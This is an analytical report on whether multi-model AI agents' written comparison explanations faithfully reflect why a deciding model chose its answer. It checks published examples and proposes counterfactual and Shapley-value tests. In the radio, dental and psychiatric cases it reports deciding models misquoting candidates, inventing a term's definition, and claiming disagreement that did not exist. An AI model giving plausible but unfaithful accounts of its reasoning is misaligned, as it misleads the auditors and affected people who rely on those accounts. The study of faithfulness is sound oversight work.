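# Whether an AI agent's explanations from comparing several models reflect the real reasons for its decisions

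## What a comparison explanation is and what it would mean for it to be faithful

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in several steps, often calling tools or other models. Some agents give the same task to several language models, and another model then compares the answers, decides on a result and writes an explanation. Developers often present that comparison as the explanation of the decision. A doctor or a loan applicant might read, for example, that two models agreed, one did not, and the agent followed the two. But the agreement may not be what produced the decision, and most of the relevant experiments have tested only one part of such a system.

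In this report, member models are the models that answer the task independently, and each one's answer is a candidate output. The deciding model, which some papers call the reasoning agent, the aggregator or the judge, reads the candidate outputs and produces the final answer. A comparison explanation is the deciding model's written account of how the candidate outputs agreed or differed and why it chose as it did.

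### How the pipeline works

*Towards Responsible and Explainable AI Agents with Consensus-Driven Reasoning* (Bandara, Hewa and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical design and applies it to five tasks: writing news podcasts, reading muscle-reflex recordings, grading gum inflammation in dental photographs, suggesting psychiatric diagnoses and classifying radio signals. The software sends the same prompt and input data to every member model. The models come from different makers and run in parallel. None receives another's output, so differences between the candidate outputs cannot come from one model reacting to another. The software keeps every candidate output word for word.

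The deciding model starts only after all the members have finished. It receives their candidate outputs, the original task, the input data and any policy rules, and Bandara and colleagues make it the "sole decision authority". Their sample code puts all of this in one block of text, with the task at the top and the candidates below it, and a single call to the model returns the final output.

The deciding model receives the patient's conversation or the dental photograph along with the members' answers, so it has everything it needs to do the task alone. Bandara and colleagues instruct it to consolidate the answers and not to make an independent diagnosis, but nothing in the architecture stops it from reaching its own answer before reading the others. They also tell it to prefer diagnoses that several models support. If it then writes that it followed the majority, it is repeating its instructions,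 and it could do so whether or not the majority affected its decision.

In the version of *Council Mode* that Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) described in April 2026, one model reads three candidate outputs and writes an answer in four parts: the points all three share, the contradictions, the points only one candidate makes, and an overall analysis. A later version, which they tested in September 2026, splits this job between an analyst model and a separate writer. The analyst reads the question and the three candidates, labelled only A, B and C. It writes a long working text that covers each candidate's relevant claims, their agreements, their disagreements and how to resolve them, and the reasons for leaving claims out, and that ends with an outline of the answer. The software saves this text and gives it to the writer along with the question. The writer never sees the candidates and is instructed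 not to mention them. The finished answer therefore shows the reader no comparison, and a reviewer has to open the saved analysis to find one. The analyses averaged 7,150 words and the answers 4,746.

This inspectable council is useful for studying faithfulness because the candidates can influence the final answer only through the written comparison, so a reviewer can trace single items from the candidates to the answer. In a task about insurance for investigative journalists, the analyst listed among its exclusions any ranking of two named insurers as "best" without a comparison of their policy wordings, and the final answer gave conditional advice and no firm ranking. The answers also appear to draw heavily on the candidates. Across 100 research tasks, the final answers met 2,305 of the positive criteria in the scoring guide, and at least one candidate had already met 2,284 of those. The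 model that served as both analyst and writer scored 50.19 alone and 70.98 as part of the council.

Even so, the only evidence of why the analyst kept one claim and dropped another is what the analyst wrote, so the same problem remains at the analysis stage. The split also did not isolate how much the analysis contributes to the result. When Wu and colleagues had a single call read the candidates and write the answer directly, the mean score fell only to 69.12, and on the 68 tasks where both arrangements reported the same model version, the single call scored 1.69 points higher. They conclude that estimating the analyst's contribution would require a controlled experiment on that component.

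### The preserved record and the written account

People call two things "the explanation" in these systems. One is the preserved record of the prompts, candidate outputs and final answer, without any account of why that answer was chosen. The other is the comparison explanation that the deciding model writes.

Bandara and colleagues are referring to the record when they write that explainability in their architecture "is not generated post hoc" and comes from observable differences between the models. They are right about the record, because the candidate outputs exist before the decision and no model wrote them to justify it. The outputs show what material the deciding model had and whether the other models disagreed, but they contain no reason for the final choice. A reader who sees two candidates for refusal, one for approval and a final refusal will tend to assume that the majority won.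 The record would be the same if the deciding model had worked out the answer from the original data, or had simply repeated the first candidate in the list.

The written account gives a reason for the decision, but it comes from the model that made the decision. Bandara and colleagues criticise earlier systems for relying on this kind of justification. Their own deciding model's rationale is the same kind, although that model has more material to refer to.

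In practice, a system can also keep records without explaining a model's decision. In the podcast workflow, the deciding model returns only a finished script, so there is a record but no comparison explanation. Microsoft's Model Council, a feature of its Copilot research assistant, keeps each model's full report and adds a summary of where they agree and differ, but the user chooses, so there is no machine decision for the summary to explain.

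Comparing the agent's written explanation with the log of its actions is still useful. In *From Features to Actions*, a study of how to explain agents' behaviour over many steps, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent's reasoning traces are self-reported and can diverge from what drove its behaviour. They recommend matching each stated intention to the logged action and showing where the two differ. This check catches a misquoted candidate or a tool call that never took place, but it cannot show which candidate influenced the decision, because the log doesn't record that.

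### Faithful, plausible, post-hoc and contrastive

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws the standard distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. A faithful comparison explanation therefore names the factors that caused the decision. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator that learns from explanations people have written. It will produce convincing prose about a model's decision, but nothing ties that prose to how the model decided. Conversely, *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model can get an answer wrong and still faithfully report the bad reasoning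 that led to it.

Asking people whether an explanation seems right therefore does not measure its faithfulness, and neither does testing whether they work better with it than without it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Disagreement among members may well be a sign that an answer is unreliable, so a comparison explanation could be useful in the same way and still misstate why the deciding model made its choice.

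Jacovi and Goldberg add two cautions that apply to multi-model agents. First, calling a system interpretable by design is only a claim until someone verifies it, so agents like those of Bandara and colleagues, which they call "explainable by design", have to pass the same tests as any other system. Second, faithfulness is a matter of degree. Every explanation leaves something out, so a determined critic can find a counterexample to almost any method. It is more useful to ask how far one can rely on a method, and for which kinds of input.

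Writers use "post-hoc" in two senses. Chaduvula and colleagues use it for methods that explain a model's behaviour after the model has run, without altering the model. In the sense that matters for comparison explanations, an explanation is post-hoc if the model had already fixed its decision when it produced the explanation, so the explanation cannot have shaped the decision. The order of the text does not show whether an explanation is post-hoc in this second sense. In the psychiatric workflow, Bandara and colleagues ask the deciding model to compare the members' predictions before it writes the diagnosis, but a model may have settled on a diagnosis before it starts writing the comparison. A post-hoc explanation can also be correct, as when someone accurately reports afterwards why they took an umbrella.

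A comparison explanation is contrastive. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) observes that people who ask "why P?" usually mean "why P, rather than Q?". P is called the fact, and Q, the alternative they have in mind, is called the foil. Someone who asks why a firm hired one applicant may want to know why it hired anyone, or why it did not hire a particular rival, and these questions have different answers. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of what the social sciences know about explanation, gives an everyday example. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed. It doesn't explain why she opened the door rather than turning on the air conditioning, since the heat was an equally good reason for both.

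Contrasts make explanation easier because the explanation can leave out everything the fact and the foil have in common. But they can also let a weak reason go unnoticed. Suppose a deciding model writes that it chose candidate A because A cites the applicant's payslip. That may explain why it chose A over C, if C ignores the payslip, but it doesn't explain why it chose A over B if B cites the payslip too. Neither contrast covers the answer the deciding model would have given without seeing any candidates, which is a foil that doesn't appear in the candidate list.

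### Three claims inside one explanation

A comparison explanation usually runs together claims of three kinds, and they call for different evidence.

A comparison explanation reports each member model's output. Anyone who has the preserved record can read it to check whether the report is accurate.

A comparison explanation may also state why a member model gave its answer, for instance that it was more cautious than the others. The deciding model is often guessing about this. In the psychiatric and radio-signal workflows, Bandara and colleagues have each member return only a label, such as a disorder with its code or the class of a signal, so the outputs contain no reasons to report. Where members do give reasons, those are self-explanations, which may not be faithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a language model has no access to the internal process that generates its outputs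 and produces its explanations by the same means as its answers. A deciding model that reads only another model's text is no better able to tell why that model answered as it did.

The explanation also states why the deciding model chose as it did. This claim makes the text an explanation of the decision, and it is the hardest to check because nothing in the record directly confirms or refutes it. For example, a deciding model might write "A and B advise refusing the loan and C advises granting it, so I follow the majority" when it in fact always repeats whichever candidate comes first. A reviewer who checked the stored outputs would find that the sentence reports the advice of A, B and C correctly. To discover that the stated reason is false, the reviewer would have to change the order of the candidates and run the decision again.

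### Why the difference matters for audits and appeals

Herrewijnen and colleagues say that models' explanations could help people audit, debug and contest decisions in automated workflows, but that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. In the loan example, an applicant who believes the majority account might prove that B misread her payslip. With B corrected, two of the three candidates would favour her, but she would still be refused because A comes first. An auditor with the same account would look for errors in the members and miss the fault in the deciding model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who receives a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in such a case.

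European law sets a similar standard. In 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on a case in which an Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, the company responsible must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, but it may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, a legal commentary, adds that the company must explain any discrepancy between the result of the actual profiling and the result it communicated.

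The EU's AI Act entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" when certain decisions involving high-risk AI systems seriously affect them. The explanations must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*.

Neither the press release nor the article mentions systems that compare several models. But if an algorithm is too unwieldy to count as an explanation, raw candidate outputs probably are too, and a company would be tempted to send the deciding model's tidy comparison instead. That comparison would easily be clear enough. But it would describe the procedure "actually applied" only if it correctly stated why the deciding model made its choice, which the company cannot verify by checking the quotations.

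## Published explanations checked against the outputs they compare

Checking the quotations is still a sensible first step because it takes little effort. Bandara and colleagues published a worked example from each of their five workflows. In the examples about a radio signal, a dental photograph and a psychiatric interview, the member models' outputs are at most a few lines each, so a reader can compare the deciding model's account with them word by word.

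### The radio signal

In this workflow, the member models look at a spectrogram, a picture of how a radio signal's energy varies over time and frequency. They are instructed to return a single class label, such as "WiFi" or "Bluetooth", or "Unknown" if the signal fits no known class. In the published table, Pixtral and Qwen both answered "SSVT unknow" and Llama answered "unknown".

The deciding model described these outputs differently. It suggested that Pixtral's "unknow" was a typo for "unknown" and took it as a sign of doubt. But it wrote that Qwen "just says" SSVT, called Qwen confident, and reported "a majority pointing towards SSVT". It tentatively chose SSVT and recommended further analysis.

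If the table is correct, Qwen was no more confident than Pixtral, since the two gave the same answer. The majority for SSVT is also doubtful, because "unknown", allowing for the spelling, appears in all three outputs and SSVT in only two, and the deciding model had instructions to prefer the class that several models support. "SSVT unknow" may also be a single class name that the members learned in training. If so, neither Pixtral nor Qwen was expressing doubt. The table doesn't give the correct answer for this signal, so it can't show which reading was right.

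The table may be wrong, though. Qwen's row is not the only mismatch, since the table gives Llama's answer as "unknown" while the deciding model quoted it as "Unknow". The table also contains "keyboard_arrow_down", the name of a web page icon, which someone probably copied from a browser along with the outputs. An error in the same copying could have put "unknow" into Qwen's row, in which case the deciding model reported Qwen's answer correctly and the mistake is in the paper. Readers would need the original log to check this. From the paper alone, they can establish only that the explanation and the printed outputs don't match.

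The deciding model also wrote that SSVT stands for "Sudden Signal Variation Transient". This cannot be a copying error, because the phrase appears in none of the prompts or member outputs that Bandara and colleagues printed for this case. Their prompt forbids the deciding model to use outside knowledge of the field. Later in the same text, the model suggested checking whether SSVT is a standard term at all. A security analyst reading quickly could easily mistake the made-up definition for an established one.

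If the deciding model did misread Qwen's output, its explanation is inaccurate as a report but could still be faithful, because the misreading may be what tipped the decision towards SSVT. In the loan example, by contrast, the quotations were accurate but the stated reason was false. A misquotation is a good reason to distrust the decision, whether or not the stated reason was the real one.

### The teeth

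Dentists identify each tooth by two digits. The first digit gives the quarter of the mouth, with 1 and 2 in the upper jaw and 3 and 4 in the lower. The member models grade the gum around each visible tooth from 0 (no inflammation) to 3 (severe). This is Bandara and colleagues' most informative example because they printed the members' grades together with a recorded observation of the same mouth. A dash means no grade appears for that tooth.

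| Tooth | Recorded observation | Pixtral | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11, 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12, 23 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 13 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 22 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 14 | – | – | – | 3 |
| 31, 33 | 2 | – | – | 2 |
| 32, 43 | 3 | – | – | 3 |
| 41, 42 | 3 | – | – | 2 |

Siding with the majority worked well for two of the upper teeth. Only Llama graded tooth 22 too high, and only Llama reported severe inflammation at tooth 14, which the deciding model called a possible overestimation. The same approach worked badly for tooth 13, where Pixtral's grade of 1 matched the observation but Qwen and Llama gave grade 2. All of Pixtral's other grades for the upper jaw also matched. The deciding model grouped tooth 13 with teeth 12 and 23 as "consistently marked with gingivitis level 2 across most predictions" and added that severity varied slightly. It did not name any model in the assessment,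 so a dentist would have to open the stored outputs to find out which one had disagreed.

The explanation for the lower jaw is worse. Pixtral and Qwen returned no predictions for it, while Llama found all six teeth that the observation lists as inflamed, grading four correctly and the other two one grade too low. The deciding model first stated, correctly, that only one model had provided predictions there. A few sentences later it called the lower-jaw findings "less reliable due to model disagreement", but there were no other predictions for Llama's to disagree with. Pixtral and Qwen could have graded the gums as healthy, and neither did. They may have been unable to detect the lower teeth or may have failed to complete the task.

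Bandara and colleagues repeat the mistake in their commentary. They write that predictions for the lower jaw "diverge more substantially" and that the deciding model was right to lower its confidence. The deciding model reasonably recommended that a clinician or a further image confirm the findings before anyone relied on them, and a dentist who followed that advice would have found the inflammation. But the explanation, taken literally, would lead the dentist to think that two models had looked at the lower jaw and found it healthy.

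The upper-jaw result fits the majority account, but it fits equally well with at least one other, that the deciding model copied Qwen and then described the result as a consensus. Taking the majority grade for each of the six teeth on which all three models reported gives exactly the grades that Qwen gave. The deciding model also listed the teeth in the same order as Qwen's output: 11, 21, 22, 12, 13, 23. That could be a sign of copying, but listing the mildly inflamed teeth before the moderately inflamed ones produces the same order.

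Copied mistakes are slightly better evidence. Llama listed tooth 13 in the lower jaw, although 13 is an upper tooth by definition, and the deciding model repeated this without comment. The photograph probably did not suggest this error, so Llama's text almost certainly influenced the wording of the explanation. It is less clear whether Llama's text influenced the assessment, because the deciding model included the error in a passage about findings it was treating as unreliable.

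### The psychiatric interview

The third example is a very short conversation. A patient reports flashbacks from an accident, the doctor asks whether they avoid reminders, and the patient says they avoid driving and loud noises. The recorded diagnosis is post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Llama-3 and Mistral both answered PTSD, but Qwen answered "Unknown".

The deciding model reported these three labels correctly. It credited Mistral with adding the code from the DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, but overlooked the small detail that Mistral had left off the last digit.

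The deciding model first went through the conversation and wrote "These are classic signs of PTSD". It then turned to the members' predictions, wrote that the agreement between Llama-3 and Mistral "strengthens" the diagnosis, and concluded that the answer should be PTSD "given the majority agreement and symptom alignment". If we take this order at face value, the model reached a diagnosis before using the members' predictions, and the majority did little more than confirm it. But the order is limited evidence, because the members' outputs were probably in the model's input from the start and could have affected its first sentence about the symptoms. The symptoms and the majority might also each have been enough alone to produce the answer.

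The clinical reasoning also has gaps. The deciding model listed the main criteria for PTSD, which include changes in mood or thinking and symptoms of heightened arousal, and wrote that a patient needs "just a subset from each category". But the conversation contains nothing about mood or thinking, and the model had noted that the conversation doesn't mention hypervigilance or sleep problems. The diagnosis therefore doesn't follow from the model's own rule, and Qwen's "Unknown" looks defensible.

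The deciding model's explanation also mentions acute stress disorder, a similar condition that occurs within a month of the trauma, but gives almost no reason to reject it. The explanation states that the conversation gives no dates, then favors PTSD partly because PTSD "typically lasts longer". That describes the disorder in general, not how long this patient has had symptoms. The explanation also states that avoidance and flashbacks fit PTSD better, without explaining why.

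These gaps could mean that the criteria didn't decide the answer and the model was justifying one it already had. They would look much the same if the model had reasoned badly and reported that reasoning faithfully.

The deciding model guessed at the reason for Qwen's answer, which was the single word "Unknown". It wrote, "Maybe the model is more cautious or requires more symptoms", and later suggested that Qwen might have needed evidence of hypervigilance or poor sleep. The instructions that Bandara and colleagues print for the members forbid expressions of uncertainty "unless no DSM-5 diagnosis applies", so "Unknown" should mean that no diagnosis fits, not that Qwen was being cautious. The deciding model marked its first guess with "maybe", but by the end it referred to "Qwen's uncertainty" as if it were established.

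The members' agreement may also be weaker evidence than it seems. The same example appeared two months earlier in *Standardization of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2025), which described the psychiatric system on its own. That paper also uses the accident conversation to illustrate the records prepared for fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a general model to one task. About two thirds of the roughly 2,000 records were used for training and the rest for validation and testing, but the paper does not indicate which group this one was in. If it was in the training set, Llama-3 and Mistral may have agreed because both had already seen the answer, which would support the diagnosis much less than if they had reached it independently.

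### Prompts that supply the wording

When a deciding model writes that it followed the majority, it may only be repeating its instruction to prefer majority answers. The prompts also require it to write about agreement, whatever caused the decision. Bandara and colleagues end the dental prompt's style rules with "Maintain traceability to multi-model agreement". The muscle-reflex prompt has nearly the same line, and the psychiatric and radio prompts ask for traceability to "multi-model evidence". The required output in those last two cases also includes a passage on where the member models agreed and disagreed.

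The October paper by Bandara and colleagues gives the identical psychiatric explanation under an earlier prompt, which has no line about traceability. That prompt instructs the deciding model to analyse "the consistency, symptom alignment, and diagnostic criteria" of the predictions. The explanation goes through the diagnostic criteria and uses the phrase "symptom alignment" in its conclusion. It lacks the headed assessment and the confidence level of high, moderate or low that the later prompt requires, and reads like intermediate reasoning. The earlier prompt is therefore the more likely source. Whichever prompt produced the explanation, its stated reasons follow the wording of the instructions.

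But the October prompt cannot be the whole input. Its template has slots for the three predictions but none for the conversation, which the deciding model discusses in detail. It is also unclear which model wrote the explanation. The table's row label names OpenAI's o3, while the caption names gpt-oss, a different OpenAI model. The label may be left over from *Proof-of-TBI* (2025), an earlier system from the same group for diagnosing mild brain injury, in which o3 made the final decision. The muscle-reflex case has a similar history. *Standardization of Neuromuscular Reflex Analysis* (2025) describes a final assessment with the same findings but prints a different prompt for the deciding model.

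Testing whether the members' votes mattered would require rerunning the decision with one vote changed, using the exact prompt and model. The published papers do not establish which prompt or model was used in the psychiatric case.

Two of the prompts also allow an input that could make the comparison irrelevant. In the dental workflow, the deciding model may receive a "real observation or expert annotation" along with the members' predictions, and the muscle-reflex prompt allows a real-world observation or clinical note. A deciding model given the expert's grades could copy them and then describe whatever agreement it found among the members. This probably didn't happen in the published dental case, because the deciding model contradicted the observation on tooth 13 and expressed doubt about the lower-jaw findings that the observation confirms. But the explanation doesn't indicate whether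 an expert annotation was among the inputs, and readers would need to know this in a case where the decision matched the observation.

### The podcast script

The podcast workflow produces no explanation of how it compared the drafts, so only the published description of the method can be checked. Bandara and colleagues write that the deciding model keeps only information "consistently supported across drafts". The final script, about a US immigration operation in Charlotte, North Carolina, does not match that description. It includes videos of green-uniformed agents making arrests and the operation's Saturday start, which appear only in the OpenAI draft, and its title is a light edit of that draft's title. But it omits immigration advocates' fears of racial profiling, which appear only in the Llama draft.

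The deciding model's instructions permit this, since they allow a fact from a single draft if it fits the topic and contradicts nothing. But the published description of how the model selects material is wrong for this example. Anyone who relied on it would assume that at least two models had supported every statement in the script.

The OpenAI draft may have done so well only because it was more detailed than the others. But another paper, *A Practical Guide for Designing, Developing, and Deploying Production-Grade Agentic AI Workflows* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2025), includes the same drafts and final script, along with some of the code. In that code, the agent that writes the OpenAI draft and the agent that makes the final decision take their model from the same setting. The paper's text gives gpt-oss as an example of a deciding model, so the published run may have been set up differently.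 If the run matched the code, the deciding model was choosing between its own draft and two by other models, and a preference for its own way of writing could have produced the same script.

The prompt introduces the three drafts as coming from OpenAI, Gemini and Anthropic, but the third came from Llama, which Meta makes. In the code, the agent with "Anthropic" in its name runs on a Llama model. A comparison explanation based on this prompt would credit Anthropic with Meta's work. The mislabeling could also affect the decision, since author labels can change which answer a model prefers.

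### What the examples were meant to establish

Bandara and colleagues present their evaluation as an assessment of how well the design exposes disagreement, limits unsupported claims and leaves a trail for auditors, and they support it with illustrative cases. They did not set out to test whether the explanations were faithful. Their conclusions go beyond this evidence. For example, they write that the podcast workflow "substantially reduces hallucinated statements" compared with single models, but give no count of such statements for either. They also list reproducibility across executions among the properties they analysed, but report no repeated runs of the same case.

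The psychiatric example shows how little can be concluded from a single case. In the October paper, Bandara and colleagues say it demonstrates that the deciding model "significantly enhances diagnostic reliability". But two of the three members already had the right diagnosis, so a majority vote would have given the same answer.

Some newer systems with the same design give reviewers more evidence to check. *BaseCamp* (2026), a system that automates the processing of DNA sequencing data, has every member model cite the measurement behind its recommendation, and it reports the measurement and threshold that determined each quality-control decision. A reviewer can look up the number and see whether it crossed the threshold. This is a much firmer check than the dental or psychiatric explanations allow, although the model could still have found a correct number afterwards to justify its decision.

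*Train the Trainers* (2026), which applies the design to mental health support among soldiers, makes a stronger claim about what causes the decision. The deciding model is supposed to weigh the evidence that each member provides, "rather than simply selecting a majority outcome". A published example could begin to support this claim if the deciding model went against the majority and the minority had the better evidence. The radio, dental and psychiatric examples include no such case. In each, the deciding model chose what it identified as the majority answer or, for the lower jaw, did not rely on a model that no other model agreed with.

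## What has to be true for the comparison to be the cause

Bandara and colleagues base their case for explainability on the system's design, not on the published examples, which don't show whether the majority made any difference.

### The argument, premise by premise

Bandara and colleagues write that explainability in their architecture "emerges naturally from observable differences between models" and from the stored outputs, so nobody has to produce it after the fact. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

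1. The member models answer the task separately, before there is any decision to justify.
2. The software stores their answers unaltered and passes all of them to the deciding model.
3. The deciding model makes its decision by comparing those answers.
4. The explanation it writes describes the comparison it made.

If all four are true, the explanation is faithful and not post-hoc. Anyone with the code can check the first two, and the published sample code satisfies both.

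Having the models answer separately rules out copying, but it establishes less than Bandara and colleagues claim. They write that isolation ensures that differences between the outputs come from genuine differences in the models' reasoning, capacity and biases. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one model can give two different answers to the same prompt, and a difference between two models' answers may be due only to chance. Agreement is ambiguous too, because models can share mistakes. Wu and colleagues cite studies of correlated errors as a reason not to treat agreement as independent confirmation, and they instruct their analyst model that agreement among candidates does not establish truth.

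The design gives no evidence for the third premise, because the code shows only that the candidate outputs are in the deciding model's prompt, not what the model does with them. If the third premise is false, the fourth is too, since there was no deciding comparison to describe. The fourth can also be false when the third is true. For example, a deciding model might compare the candidates, choose the longest one, and write that it chose the one with the best evidence.

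Many researchers made a similar mistake with attention, the weights that a language model places on different words of its input. They treated these weights as a built-in explanation of the model's output. The weights are visible, and the model computes them on the way to its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg use attention as their example of an "inherently interpretable" mechanism whose faithfulness later studies questioned.

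### What the deciding model has and what it uses

The closest measurements of whether a system used the material it had come from systems that retrieve documents and cite them in their answers. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a system that answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites document 1. The output would be the same whether the system took the answer from document 1 or already had it from training and then looked for a document that agreed.

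Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often each happens. They took a number, often a date, that appeared both in a model's answer and in the retrieved passages, changed it to a false value throughout the passages, and asked the question again. A model that gave the false value was relying on the passages, and one that repeated the original was relying on memory. Across six small open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims came from memory. In the four models that cited consistently, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation.

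So in this setting, it was right most of the time to infer that a model used information because it had been given that information. The inference was least reliable when the model could answer without the passages. For one mid-sized model, 13.2% of the claims came from memory in that case, compared with 2.9% when it could not. Developers tend to choose a strong deciding model that could often do the task alone, which is when the inference is weakest. The rates may not carry over to an agent comparing models, because the models tested had at most 14 billion parameters and were given documents, not other models' answers.

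Checking whether a cited passage supports a claim can't show whether the claim came from the passage or from memory, since the passage would support it either way. Abbas and colleagues report that an automatic support checker did no better than chance at picking out the claims from memory, and they give the same explanation. But the edited passages in their experiment contradicted those claims and the checker missed this, so the result is probably due partly to a weak checker. The argument holds without their result, and it applies equally to a deciding model's quotations from the candidates.

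### The causal graph

A causal graph has an arrow from one factor to another wherever a change in the first could change the second. For a pipeline like that of Bandara and colleagues, the arrows are:

```
task                                    →  candidate outputs
task                                    →  decision
candidate outputs                       →  decision
order, labels, instructions, training   →  decision
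all of the above                        →  explanation
```

The decision is D = f(T, C₁, C₂, C₃, U), where T is the task, C₁ to C₃ are the candidate outputs and U is everything else that affects the deciding model. *Project Ariadne* (2026), a method for auditing single agents, has the same structure, with the agent's answer depending on both the question and the agent's written reasoning. If the deciding model writes its comparison before its answer, the explanation may also affect the decision, but the order of the text doesn't guarantee that it does.

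Because the task affects both the candidate answers and the final decision, they will tend to agree even if the candidates have no influence on the decision. On an easy case, every competent model, including the deciding model, answers X. So if a developer reports that the final answer matched the majority in, say, 95% of cases, that is very little evidence that the system follows majorities.

Splitting the deciding model in two does not remove the direct path, because in the council that Wu and colleagues tested, the writer can still add what it knows and the analyst can still work out its own answer. The other factors also remain. In all 100 tasks, GPT appeared first as A, Gemini second as B and Claude third as C. If the analyst favoured A, nobody could tell from these runs whether it favoured the first position or GPT's answers. The software removed the models' names but left the answers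 otherwise intact, including any phrasing that would identify their source.

Nobody can list everything in U, but a tester doesn't have to, as Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. In their example, a model is told that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and it answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When the tester inserts one word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model answers that Jordan wanted to take the credit. Everything else influencing the model was the same both times, so the word caused the change, and a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention it. This works only if chance isn't also changing the answer. Cheah and colleagues turned off random word choice, but a tester who can't do that has to measure how often the answer changes without an edit.

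### Three deciding models with one explanation

Suppose that all three candidates answer X. The deciding model also answers X and writes, "All three models independently reached X, so the answer is X." At least three quite different deciding models could produce this:

- Majority gives whichever answer most of the candidates give.
- Solver works out the task alone, arrives at X, and ignores the candidates.
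- Copier repeats candidate 1.

The preserved record is the same for all three, and the quotation is accurate for all three, but the stated reason is true only of Majority. To tell them apart, someone has to change the candidates. With two possible answers there are eight combinations:

| Candidates 1, 2, 3 | Majority | Solver | Copier |
|---|---|---|---|
| X X X | X | X | X |
| Y X X | X | X | Y |
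| X Y X | X | X | X |
| X X Y | X | X | X |
| X Y Y | Y | X | X |
| Y X Y | Y | X | Y |
| Y Y X | Y | X | Y |
| Y Y Y | Y | X | Y |

Replacing candidates one at a time can miss their influence on the final answer. Suppose we replace one candidate at a time with Y, and score that candidate 1 if the final answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. This correctly gives Copier (1, 0, 0) and Solver (0, 0, 0). But Majority also gets (0, 0, 0), even though its answer depends only on the candidates, because two candidates for X always remain.

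The Shapley value avoids this by testing each candidate with every possible combination of the others. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the early 1950s to divide a group's gains among its members. The calculation starts with all three candidates at Y and switches them to X one at a time, in some order. If a switch changes the final answer to X, that candidate gets a credit of 1 for that order. A candidate's Shapley value is its average credit over all six possible orders.

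For Majority, the second switch always changes the answer. Each candidate comes second in two of the six orders, so each has a value of 1/3. For Copier, the answer changes whenever candidate 1 switches, so the values are (1, 0, 0). Solver's answer was X before any switch, so the values are (0, 0, 0).

The same calculation as a formula, for n candidates, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

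where the sum runs over every set S of candidates that leaves out candidate i, |S| is the number of candidates in S, and v(S) is 1 if the system answers X when exactly the candidates in S say X, and 0 otherwise. With three candidates, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one and 1/3 for the set of two. For candidate 1 under Majority, this gives 1/3 × 0 + 1/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3. Under Copier, every difference is 1 and the weights add up to 1.

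The values always add up to the difference between the top and bottom rows of the table. If the system still answers X in the bottom row, where all three candidates say Y, the candidates taken together did not decide this case, even if the explanation cites consensus. Two extra runs, Y X X and Y Y Y, are enough to distinguish Majority, Solver and Copier.

### Why single replacements fail when the members agree

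Majority's decision is overdetermined, since any two of the candidates would have been enough to produce it. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) discusses the same problem in an election won by 11 votes to 0. Removing any single vote would not have changed the result, so by that simple test no vote caused the victory. Chockler and Halpern instead ask whether a vote would have mattered under some other circumstances. If five of the eleven had voted the other way, each remaining vote would have been decisive. They define a voter's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make that vote decisive. Here k is 5, so the degree is 1/6. For Majority with three candidates at X, one change is enough, so each candidate's degree is 1/2. These degrees are not shares, so they needn't add up to 1.

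The failure is general. *MeClear* (2026), which studies the stored memories of AI agents, proves that when any one of a group of memories is enough to cause some harm, removing one memory at a time gives each a score of zero, whereas the Shapley value divides the harm equally among them. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure when every agent in a team has an identical clone, because the clone can do the work of whichever agent is removed.

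How much this matters depends on the team. In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) removed agents from teams of language models working on four sets of tasks, and compared single removals with Shapley values. The two methods often ranked the agents similarly, particularly in teams with one indispensable agent, and single removals used between about a half and a twelfth as many tokens as Shapley values. But on a set of office tasks where two agents had the same role, single removals gave most agents a score near zero, and the correlation between the two rankings fell to between 0.10 and 0.50. Every member of a consensus pipeline has the same role by design, so I expect it to behave more like the office team.

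Single replacements are also weakest when all the members agree, which is when a comparison explanation sounds most convincing. They work well on a split vote such as X, X and Y, where changing either X to Y reverses Majority's answer.

Current methods still rely on single changes. In *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) block one message channel between agents at a time and measure its importance by the resulting drop in the system's score. Two channels that carry the same information can both get an importance of zero, although the system needs one of them. In *IF-MAP*, Mao, Lu and colleagues (2026) reword one agent's prompt at a time to find the agent most worth improving. That suits a developer who plans to improve only one agent, but why a system reached a past decision is a different question.

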